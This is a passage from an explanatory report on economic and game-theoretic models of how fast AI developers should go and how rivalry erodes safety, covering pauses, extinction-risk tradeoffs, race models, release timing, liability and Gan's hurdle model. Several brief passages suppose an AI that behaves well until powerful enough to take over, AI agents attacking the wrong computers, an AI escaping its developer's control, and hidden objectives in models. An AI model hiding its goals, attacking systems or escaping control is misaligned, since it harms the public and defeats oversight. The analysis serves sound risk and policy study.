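A pause can also cover the inputs to AI progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), want a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom reports that it would include computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms. Chips would be much easier to control than algorithm research, because they sit in large data centres that use a lot of electricity. Bostrom worries that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism.

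A milder solution is to let the chips accumulate but limit the share used for capability research afterwards, as in Gan's plan for a year of safety work. A developer with no rivals could decide to do this alone. Competitors coming out of a shared pause would each be tempted to use all their chips for capability research, so they would probably need a rule for the restart as well as the pause.

### What growth is worth

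Delay also postpones any benefits AI would bring. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster economic growth. He imagines a single decision-maker acting for everyone, so his analysis leaves out competition.

In the 2023 working paper, Jones supposes that each year of advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. The decision-maker should continue using AI until 1 percent of the value of people's lives exceeds the value of 10 percent more consumption, which happens when a year of life is worth more than ten times what a person consumes in a year. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is about 6, and it rises as people get richer.

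How quickly the ratio rises depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption brings the same gain in wellbeing, and the ratio is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption relative to today's. The ratio reaches 10 when c is e^4, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10 percent growth. The chance of extinction during those years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33 percent. If γ is 2, the ratio is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is only about 1.57.

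| γ | Consumption at the stopping point (today = 1) | Years of AI use | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

The answer is just as sensitive to the annual risk. If that risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the decision-maker should stop when the ratio reaches 5. The ratio is already 6, so the best choice is never to start, whichever value of γ in the table is right. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

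Longer lives would justify much more risk than greater wealth would. In Jones's second model, people face a one-time extinction risk when they adopt AI. With γ at 2, 10 percent growth justifies a risk of up to 4.9 percent. Even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 7.1 percent, because people who already have plenty gain little from more. But if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit with 10 percent growth would be 29 percent. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does, because they are the same kind of good that extinction puts at risk.

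Waiting doesn't make AI safer in these models, and Jones acknowledges that delay might be best if it did. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to allow pauses to improve safety. After correcting a coding error in August 2025, Houlden found that pausing was sometimes the best choice.

### What lives are worth

Bostrom includes safety progress from the start, and he counts lives instead of consumption. He compares building superintelligence to surgery for a fatal heart condition. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it, and waiting for a better surgeon is also risky.

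Bostrom supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. He calculates that if the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years.

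Now suppose that people can wait. The risk starts at 50 percent, and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. In the first year of waiting, the risk falls by 5 percentage points, which adds an average of 70 years of life per person. About 2.5 percent of people die that year, and each loses a 50 percent chance of living 1,400 years. Averaged over everyone, that is a loss of about 17 years per person, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. As the risk falls, each year of research removes less of it, while the people who die waiting lose a better chance of a long life. The gain and the loss become equal after 9.4 years, when the risk is about 19 percent.

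Bostrom makes the same comparison as Binder, but with a different background danger. In the earlier example, a background danger of 0.2 percent a year meant launching at a risk of just under 2 percent. Bostrom counts ordinary deaths, mostly from disease and old age, which makes his background danger 2.5 percent a year, so he accepts about ten times as much risk.

The result depends mostly on two assumptions, one of which is a life expectancy of 1,400 years with superintelligence. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk when choosing between building it now and never building it would fall from 97 percent to 33 percent.

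The other assumption is that only people alive today count. Extinction would prevent future generations from existing, while ordinary deaths don't, so somebody who cares about those generations should use a background danger closer to Binder's and wait much longer. Bostrom doesn't take that perspective in this paper, though he notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

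Not everyone alive today accepts the gamble either. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should generally prefer an earlier launch than younger people, since they have less time to wait. But Häggström writes in *Full Speed Ahead* that he is 58 and fears AI will kill him before he reaches 65. He calls the argument for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

### Harms that people can learn from

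Jones and Bostrom both treat the catastrophe as a single event that ends everything. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study harms that society learns about over time and find that it is best to adopt a new technology gradually. Jones summarises an earlier version of their work as showing that it can be best to adopt a technology later if its harms are partly irreversible.

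Suppose a technology would bring a benefit of 1 in its first year if everyone used it, but has a 10 percent chance of doing permanent damage of 20, which would become clear within the year. If everyone adopts it at once, the expected damage is 2. Trying it in a tenth of the economy first gives up 0.9 of the benefit but avoids 1.8 of the expected damage, and if nothing goes wrong, everyone else can adopt it a year later. If people could repair most of the damage, reducing it to 5, the trial would avoid only 0.45 of expected damage. That is less than the 0.9 of benefit it gives up, so immediate adoption would be better.

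People learn from gradual adoption because somebody is using the technology, so a complete ban would teach them much less. But gradual adoption protects people only from harms that show up on a small scale first, such as a swarm of AI agents attacking the wrong computers. No amount of gradual adoption would reveal in time that an AI was behaving well only until it was powerful enough to take over.

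### The best pace without a rival

Together, these arguments suggest that a developer with no rivals should usually not stop for good or go as fast as it can. Stopping for good leaves people exposed to existing dangers and gives up the benefits, while going at full speed wastes the chance to learn. But in Jones's model, the decision-maker never starts if the annual risk is 2 percent, and in Bostrom's, the decision-maker launches immediately if safety research achieves nothing, even when the risk is 95 percent.

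The best pace may also change along the way. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years off and the risk is 50 percent. Safety research cuts the risk by 5 percent a year until AGI exists. Researchers can then study the real system, and the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent for the following year. If the developer could reach AGI immediately, the best choice in Bostrom's model would be to do so and then wait 1.3 years before launch, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

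Gan's scenario favours the opposite order, with the long pause near the beginning. The two scenarios differ on whether a finished system is dangerous before its developer releases it. In Bostrom's it isn't, so the only harms from waiting are ordinary deaths and postponed benefits. In Gan's it is, and the most capable model is by far the most dangerous. They also differ on whether safety research speeds up when researchers can study the real system, as Bostrom assumes, or continues at a constant rate, as in Gan's main scenario.

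Amodei's point about the models of 2023 supports Bostrom's view about learning. Gan's view about danger is also supported, by the swarm that attacked unrelated computer systems. If Bostrom and Gan are both right, the best time to slow down is somewhere between the times their views suggest, as Amodei argues.

A developer can adjust its pace as it learns about the risk. Bostrom also considers a version in which nobody knows the true risk but safety tests give clues. The best policy in that case is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. He points out that the tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

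## How does competition lead developers to cut safety?

A developer that stops after a bad test result may fall behind a rival, so it may launch the system anyway. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have modelled this choice to work out how much safety is left once every competitor has responded to the others.

### A race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

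The maximum, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 1, dropping every precaution helps a team as much as the skill gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams. If μ is 10, it helps only a tenth as much as that gap.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Teams with an enmity of 0 don't care who wins, while teams with an enmity of 1 think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

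Take two teams that know neither their own capability nor the other's. (Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in AI research at the time, since groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.) Suppose both choose the same safety level, so each wins half the time. If one team now lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, three things follow:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
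- Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the expected gain is ε × se/μ.
- It would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/2.

Each team benefits from cutting safety until the gain and the loss from a further cut are equal, at a safety level of s = μ/(2e). If μ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the winner has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster. The teams gain nothing from this risk, because each would still have won half the time if both had kept to total safety.

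With n teams, the safety level becomes μ/(en). Each team wins only one time in n, so it bears the risk of its own carelessness less often, but cutting safety improves its chances of winning as much as before. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent.

Teams behave differently if they all know one another's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and sets its safety at s. The second team must set its own safety just below s − Δ to overtake the leader, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between teams. The second team gives up when these are equal, so the highest safety level at which the leader still wins is Δ/e. With full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.2 ahead runs an 80 percent risk of disaster, and one that is 0.6 ahead runs a 40 percent risk.

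The table gives the average chance of disaster when μ is 1, worked out from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |

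In the model, more enmity between teams never lowers the risk of disaster. Adding teams usually doesn't either, but it can when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. For example, if μ (the importance of skill) is 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams cut corners and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

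Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they don't know how they compare with their rivals. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close, has a clear reason to cut safety. Without that knowledge, it can't tell whether cutting safety would change who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues show that wanting to win can be enough to make teams run a large risk of a disaster they all want to avoid, but these percentages are not forecasts. The model also can't show that rivalry is more dangerous than speed, because it assumes that rivalry is the only source of danger. In the model, a team without rivals would choose total safety, because it would win at any safety level, gain nothing from finishing sooner, and have no bystanders whose losses it could ignore.

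### When knowing about a rival helps

In that model the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it to a race between two states. If a state's capability minus its safety is k, and its rival's is j, the state wins with probability

e^(mk) / (e^(mk) + e^(mj))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is 0, the race is a coin toss. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning, and when m is 50, the same lead gives more than 99 percent. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the case in which m is infinite.

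States generally take more risk in more decisive races, where luck matters less, because a small cut in safety improves their chances of winning by more. Information about rivals can raise or lower the risk. Two states may discover that they are far apart and compete less hard, or that they are nearly level and cut safety drastically. But even evenly matched states have little reason to take risks if luck will probably decide the outcome. In one example with high enmity, openness about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness (m) is above 6, and safer when it is below 6.

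Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961, Americans learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles. The United States already had 40, but it kept building and had over 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race to illustrate the danger of openness. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The United States then hurried to launch its own satellite, failing in December and succeeding in January.

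Both cases are better evidence that rivalry increases speed than that it reduces safety. The missile case involves hundreds of extra weapons, which are dangerous no matter how carefully a country builds them.

Frontier developers publish test scores for many of their models, so they have a rough idea of how close they are to each other. Whether this makes them more careful depends on how decisive a small lead would be. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could catch up. A small lead would matter much less if rivals could quickly copy each advance.

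The loser of a race can also cause a disaster along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider the case where overall safety depends partly on the loser's precautions. In the two-team example, the risk rises from 50 to 75 percent when the winner's and loser's precautions matter equally. The risk rises because each side bears less of the danger from its own carelessness, and with full enmity it doesn't value making a rival's success safer.

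A laggard may take the biggest gamble. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can use a technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind tends to give up. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, cutting corners may be its only chance of winning, and the danger falls if it catches up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a narrower lead always increases the danger when everyone's capabilities are known, so the two models differ on whether close races are the most dangerous.

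### Rivalry and resources

Neither model can separate developers that move fast because they are rich from those that do so because they are afraid. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) makes this distinction. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe.

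According to one analysis, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more dangerous. Giving every firm more resources also makes AGI arrive sooner, but it makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below a critical number and more dangerous if it is above.

The critical number of firms is also the point at which AGI stops being worth having for the firms. Above that number, firms race even though they expect to end up worse off. Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita teach. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

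A small example, which is not from their paper and uses invented numbers, reproduces these results. Each developer spends a share x of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. If it reaches AGI first, the chance of catastrophe equals x. Safe AGI is worth 1 to the developer that builds it and nothing to the others, and a catastrophe costs every developer 1. One unit of resources spent entirely on speed would produce AGI in ten years on average, and developers discount the future at 10 percent a year. If there are n developers with R units each, and each makes its best choice given what the others do, x solves

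(1 − 4x) + Rx[(n − 1) − (3n − 1)x] = 0

| Developers | Risk with 1 unit each | Average wait for AGI | Risk with 10 units each | Average wait for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 44 years | 14% | 6.9 years |
| 3 | 25% | 13 years | 25% | 1.3 years |
| 5 | 27% | 7.5 years | 28% | 0.7 years |
| 10 | 29% | 3.4 years | 31% | 0.3 years |

If one developer holds all ten units, AGI takes about seven years and carries a 14 percent risk. Splitting the units evenly among ten developers halves the time and doubles the risk.

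With three developers, the risk is 25 percent however rich they are. Each developer has a one-in-three chance of winning, and three quarters of those wins are safe, so it has a 25 percent chance of gaining 1. It also has a 25 percent chance of losing 1 in a catastrophe. AGI is therefore worth nothing to it on average, so it doesn't care when AGI arrives.

A developer with no competitors still wants AGI soon, because AGI is valuable. While its resources are scarce, it accepts some extra risk to shorten a long wait. As it gets richer, the wait becomes short anyway, so it can be careful.

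With ten developers, each has a 7 percent chance of gaining 1 but a 29 percent chance of losing 1, so each would like AGI to arrive later. While the developers are poor, going slowly delays the danger by a useful amount. Once the other nine are rich, AGI will arrive within months whatever the tenth does, so the tenth gains very little time by holding back and puts slightly more into trying to win.

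In the table, a lone developer with ten units reaches AGI in 6.9 years, only slightly sooner than five developers with one unit each, who take 7.5 years. But the risk is 14 percent with the lone developer, whose speed comes from abundance, and 27 percent with the five, who are driven by rivalry. If Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is a good guide, opportunity-driven progress is safer than racing at the same speed because a developer without rivals spends more of its resources on safety.

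The example assumes that developers can buy safety as soon as they have the money, but some safety work takes time no matter how rich they are. A rich developer that reaches AGI in seven years might therefore be less safe than a poor one that takes 44 years, even if the rich one spends a larger share of its resources on safety. When there are three or more developers, having ten times the resources brings AGI about ten times sooner without making it any safer.

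Who receives the resources also matters. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, calculate that a government often reduces the danger by subsidising computing power for a developer that cares much more about safety than its rivals, but can increase it by subsidising one that cares only somewhat more.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms can sometimes escape part of the competitive pressure by credibly promising to go slower. If rivals believe the promise, they should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. Gan treats the competitive pressure on safety as familiar and tries to measure how much of developers' speed comes from it.

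### Releasing too early and waiting too long

Competition can also affect when a company releases a system it has already built. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release an AI system immediately or test it first and release it later. Releasing early brings a lasting advantage because the firm can improve its system with data from users, use its better AI to speed up its own research, and keep customers who find switching difficult or expensive.

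Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the systems are unsafe. They are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, and one period of testing always reveals which. In each period, the whole market for a safe system is worth 1. An unsafe release costs 2 in damages, shared if both firms release, and the firms then withdraw it. A firm that releases first keeps 90 percent of the market after its rival arrives. If the firms value both periods equally, Choi and colleagues' formulas give these expected profits for one firm:

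| | Rival waits | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| **Firm releases now** | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Each firm does better by releasing now, whatever its rival does, so both release untested systems and earn 0.20 each instead of the 0.30 they would earn if both waited, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If the early firm kept only 75 percent of the market, each firm would prefer to wait if it expected its rival to wait, but would still release if it expected its rival to release. Choi and colleagues call this second case a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out. The firms could avoid it just by trusting each other to wait.

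Firms are more likely to release prematurely when their technology is similar. Similar systems are more likely to both turn out to be safe, in which case the firms share the market and an early start is valuable. In the example with a 90 percent market share, if the two systems' safety were independent, the prisoner's dilemma would revert to a game in which both firms could wait. Similarity also means that one flaw could affect both firms' products at once.

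Competition can also delay release when testing is poor and an early start is worth little. Suppose the systems have a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, damages are 1, tests catch three quarters of unsafe systems, and a firm that releases first keeps 55 percent of the market. Each firm would earn 0.10 if both released now and 0.07 if both waited. But if only one released, it would earn 0.02, while the other would earn 0.18 by waiting to see what happened, so neither firm wants to go first.

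This waiting is excessive from the firms' point of view, but everyone else may want it. When a catastrophe would do great harm to society, Choi and colleagues find that it is generally best for neither firm to release early. Their model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further damage. That may be true of a faulty chatbot, but not of an AI that had escaped its developer's control, in which case a rival's release would be a very dangerous way to learn about safety.

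In the model, as the chance that the systems are unsafe rises, competition first makes firms release too early, then makes them wait too long, and finally has no effect because no firm would release early anyway. Firms may therefore stop racing if they understand a danger and expect to bear the consequences, but may not if they underestimate it or expect others to bear them.

### Does safety slow a developer down?

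These models depend on safety and speed competing for a resource, whether money, computing power or time. If safety required no such resource, a racing developer would have no reason to cut it.

For computing power, the trade-off between safety and capability may be small. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research computing power goes to safety. A company that moved this share to capability research would increase that research's computing power from 94 percent of the total to 100 percent, a gain of just over 6 percent. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, μ would be high, and teams would have little reason to cut safety.

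That estimate comes from rough labels for a single week. It also measures what a company spends, which may be much less than what safety requires. If making AI safe took half of a developer's computing power, doing so would slow its capability research a lot, and the 6 percent figure might be a result of competition.

A developer can take computing power for safety from the chips that serve its customers instead of from capability research. In one of the main calculations in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, that is the better source for a small amount of extra safety work. The developer would then give up some revenue but keep its pace of research. The result can reverse if, for example, customers value the service more.

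The conflict over time is harder to avoid. If a company is six weeks ahead and testing takes eight weeks, it can't finish testing and stay ahead, however many chips it has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this conflict as its example of how competition worsens the trade-off, since a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors.

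Developers under competitive pressure are most likely to cut safety work that has no visible effect on the product. A developer that wanted only to win would still make its model follow instructions reliably, because that makes the model easier to sell as well as safer. But customers may never notice whether anyone looked for hidden objectives in a model that already seems to work well.

Even successful safety research can lead to more risk-taking, which Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. Suppose a state can use a modest weapon with a 2 percent chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 20 percent chance, and chooses the modest one. If researchers halve the danger of the powerful weapon, the state may switch to it, raising the chance of disaster from 2 percent to 10 percent. If they instead cut the powerful weapon's danger to 1 percent, the world would be safer even if the state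 switched.

### Customers, insurers and courts

Competition often makes products safer. Airlines and carmakers lose business after fatal accidents, and AI companies could lose business when their systems leak data or delete files. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on top of an AI model and bear costs when it is unsafe, and finds that competition among them generally increases investment in making the model safe.

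This is a good argument against treating all competition as harmful, but it mostly concerns competition between an AI provider's customers. The main model doesn't cover a race between several providers.

Legal scholars have long studied whether competition leads makers of ordinary products to cut safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) distinguishes accidents that hurt the buyer from accidents that hurt other people. Buyers will pay more for a safer product if they can recognise it, so there is no immediate reason to expect competition to make firms neglect buyers' safety. Firms selling similar products may even spend too much on safety to win one another's customers. Evidence from other industries is mixed. Competition sometimes reduces product safety, and greater liability sometimes has little effect on it.

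The worst accidents people fear from AI would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. A bank might pay more for a model that doesn't leak its records, but it gains very little from paying to lower the risk of a global pandemic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies also have less reason to prevent harm that is delayed, spread among many people or hard to trace.

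Courts can reduce this problem by making developers pay for harm to others, and insurers can charge riskier developers more before anything goes wrong. But Choi and colleagues show that getting a single firm's incentives right isn't always enough. In their model, a monopolist releases at the right time if its liability equals the total harm divided by 1 + C, where C is the consumer benefit per unit of profit. If the harm is 6 and C is 2, the right liability is 2.

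That is the liability in the example where both firms released untested systems. A monopolist facing the same liability would wait and test, as society would want, but two competitors don't wait because each fears losing 90 percent of the market. With these numbers, liability would have to exceed 2.7 before each firm preferred to wait whatever its rival did.

A court could in principle set damages that high to offset the pressure to race, but it would need to know how valuable an early start was, and the firm would need enough money or insurance to pay. Lawsuits would also be impossible after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

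## How fast would a developer with no rivals go?

A developer with no rivals would still take some risks, so rivalry accounts only for the danger beyond that level. Measuring that extra danger requires estimating how fast the developer would go alone. Today's frontier developers all have rivals, so the estimates come from economic models. In Gan's model, a lone developer would be far slower and safer than three competing ones. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a lone developer might stop well before two rivals would, or at exactly the same point, depending on how profits are made.

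### What a month's delay costs

Gan's model has three developers, each of which puts a fixed share of its computing power into capability research throughout the takeoff period. If they get through the period without a catastrophe, each has a business worth 1 unit, and one also wins a prize of 3 units for commercial leadership. If any of them causes a catastrophe, all three end up with nothing.

Arriving early makes a developer more likely to win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. A year's head start multiplies its odds against each rival by about 2.5. If all three developers arrive together, each has a one-in-three chance, but one that arrives a year before the other two has a 55 percent chance.

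Suppose that all three are level and one of them considers arriving a month later. It would lose in two ways:

- Everything it hopes to gain would come a month later. Gan's developers discount the future at 3 percent a year, so this costs 0.25 percent.
- Its chance of winning the prize would fall by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth 3 units, so it would lose 0.05 units, or 2.5 percent of the 2 units it could expect.

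The loss from the delay is therefore 2.75 percent. Because only one of the three developers has slowed down, the industry's cumulative hazard falls by only a third of V, the value of a month. Delay is worthwhile only if V is at least three times that loss, or about 8.3 percent.

Gan calls this minimum the hurdle. The general formula is

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, and κ (0.075 in this case) measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. The prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain is π, which is 3 units out of 6, or 0.5.

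Discounting contributes 0.25 percent to the hurdle, and the contest motive contributes 7.5 percent. The remaining 0.50 percent is the hazard externality, which arises because the developer ignores that its delay also protects its two rivals' businesses.

If a common rule delayed all three developers by a month, none would lose ground to the others, and cumulative hazard would fall by the full V. As a group, they would gain if V exceeded 0.25 percent. A lone developer would face the same threshold, because setting N to 1 in the formula leaves only r. The threshold for racing developers is 33 times as high.

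### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

V is high when developers move fast and falls as they slow down, because safety knowledge has more time to build up. Each developer slows down until V falls to its hurdle. Gan calculates where that happens:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
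| Three developers, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A lone developer would choose the same pace as under the common rule, so in this model rivalry shortens the takeoff period by 51 months and raises the chance of catastrophe from 6 percent to 75 percent.

A developer could finish using only 0.06 percent of its computing power because the total keeps growing. Computing power that doubles every six months grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so by the end, 0.06 percent of it is more than everything the developer had at the start. The slow path consists largely of waiting for more chips, and it depends on almost six years of uninterrupted growth.

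The benefit of a common rule also depends on nobody else catching up. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, perhaps because of a foreign rival, the best research share it can set is 7.7 percent. The takeoff period then lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent, so the deadline removes more than half of the benefit.

In Gan's model, speed and risk also depend on the number of rivals. Two racing developers would take about 28 months, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four or five would put all the computing power they could into research, finish in under 15 months and run an 81 percent risk. Extra rivals can split a fixed pool of computing power in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, but each of Gan's developers brings its own.

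Gan also assumes that the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each developer's models were a separate source of danger, every new developer would add risk even if the others didn't speed up. Gan tested this version too, and total risk still rose with each developer added, from one to five.

Better safety research would narrow the gap only partly, because racing developers would speed up in response. If each month of this research taught developers 25 percent more, the risk at the original pace would fall from 75 percent to 63 percent. But racing developers would raise their research share from 50 percent to 61 percent, bringing the risk back up to 66 percent. A common rule would also let developers speed up, but their risk would still fall from 5.8 percent to 4.9 percent.

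### How much comes from the contest?

Removing the prize for speed lowers the risk from 75 percent to 12 percent. The contest therefore seems to account for 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91 percent of the gap.

But Gan also does the calculation in the opposite order, first keeping the prize and having each developer count all the danger that its research creates for the industry. The hurdle is then 2.75 percent, developers put 3.1 percent of their computing power into research, and the risk is 33 percent. The takeoff period would last about 37 months by Gan's formula for arrival dates. Removing the prize after that closes only the last 27 percentage points, or 39 percent of the gap.

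The two answers differ because the hazard externality multiplies the other reasons for speed:

| | No prize for speed | Prize for speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Each developer counts all the danger it adds** | 0.25% | 2.75% |
| **Each developer counts a third of it** | 0.75% | 8.25% |

With three developers, the externality triples whatever reason each has to hurry. Tripling a discount rate of 0.25 percent has little effect, but tripling one of 2.75 percent makes developers move at full speed. Because the contest multiplies the effect of the discount rate, the result can't be cleanly divided between the two. Gan reports the contest's share as 65 percent, the average of two ways of calculating it.

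Both forces require rivals, because a lone developer has nobody to beat to the prize and no competitor whose losses it could ignore. Removing the forces in a different order changes how the 69 points are attributed to each, but rivalry is responsible for all of them either way.

### If catastrophe is less likely

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the 75 percent figure only "for the sake of example". Gan also runs the analysis assuming a 25 percent chance of catastrophe if development goes at full speed.

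| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hurdle for racing developers | 8.3% a month | 1.7% a month |
| Chance of catastrophe under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Danger added by rivalry | 69 points | 21 points |
| Contest's part of that, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's part of that, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

Rivalry still accounts for most of the danger in the 25 percent case, but on average the hazard externality now accounts for more of it than rivalry does. A common rule would also allow faster progress. The takeoff period would last about 48 months by Gan's formula.

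At still lower levels of danger, rivalry would hardly matter, because opportunity alone would produce the same pace. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, three developers would put at least half their computing power into research even with no prize, because each month of delay would add too little safety. By the same arithmetic, a lone developer would go at full speed if the chance were below about 4 percent.

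### Where the strength of the contest comes from

Gan assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then works backwards to the value of κ that would make this their best choice. Gan didn't measure how strongly AI companies actually compete. Discounting and the hazard externality justify a hurdle of only 0.75 percent, and V at that pace is 8.3, so competition has to account for the rest.

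Gan's assumption that the racing share is 50 percent is probably not the weak point. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, another of Gan's papers, reports that at least 73 percent of one frontier developer's computing costs in its 2026 accounts went to something other than serving paying customers. When Gan raises the assumed racing share to 75 percent, the contest still explains about 92 percent of the gap if it is removed first.

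A bigger problem is that the developers in the model know how dangerous their work is. If the true chance of catastrophe is 75 percent and they know it, only a powerful motive could explain why they keep going so fast. But if executives believe the chance is 10 percent, they would go that fast even without rivals. Optimism can produce the same behaviour as competition, but in the model all of it comes from competition.

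If the contest were half as strong as Gan's fitted value, developers would put only 8 percent of their computing power into research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. If it were twice as strong, they would put in the maximum of 95 percent, and the chance would be 81 percent. So the danger from rivalry depends heavily on the strength of the contest, which nobody has observed.

### The missing opportunity

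The model also leaves out the revenue that developers earn during the takeoff period. In the model, a lone developer hurries only because it discounts the future at 3 percent a year. That is a very weak opportunity motive for an industry where one company's revenue grew tenfold in 2025, by Amodei's figures.

Gan's other paper shows a missing reason for a developer with no rivals to move quickly. Finishing the takeoff period would free the computing power used for capability research. If all of it could serve customers, the share of computing power serving them would rise from 45 percent to 95. In that paper, the value of the service grows with the square root of the computing power behind it, so the service would be worth about 45 percent more, on top of any gain from better models.

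Suppose the opportunity motive were stronger, and developers lost 2.75 percent of their expected gains for every month of delay, or 33 percent a year. Three developers would then have a hurdle of 8.25 percent even without a prize, so the contest would explain none of their speed. A lone developer would take about 37 months and run a 33 percent risk, compared with 69 months and 6 percent in Gan's version. Rivalry would still add 42 percentage points to the risk, all from the hazard externality.

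A loss of 9 percent a year would have a smaller effect. A lone developer would take 55 months and run a 12 percent risk, and the contest would have to account for 6 percentage points of the racing hurdle instead of 7.5.

Leaving out the gains from progress makes the contest look more important than it is, and makes a lone developer look slower and safer. Leaving out the cost of research has the opposite effect. Computing power used for research can't earn money from customers today, so if that cost were included, developers would need an even stronger contest to justify spending half their computing power on research. For companies whose revenue depends on having much better models next year, the gains from progress are probably the larger omission.

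### How far would rivals go before stopping?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two firms can choose when to stop for good but not how fast to go, so a careful firm stops early instead of moving slowly.

Another month of development raises all of a firm's future profits by some percentage, but it also brings some risk of losing everything. If the gain is 10 percent and the risk is 5 percent, the firm should continue. As the risk rises, it eventually equals the gain, and the firm should stop at that point.

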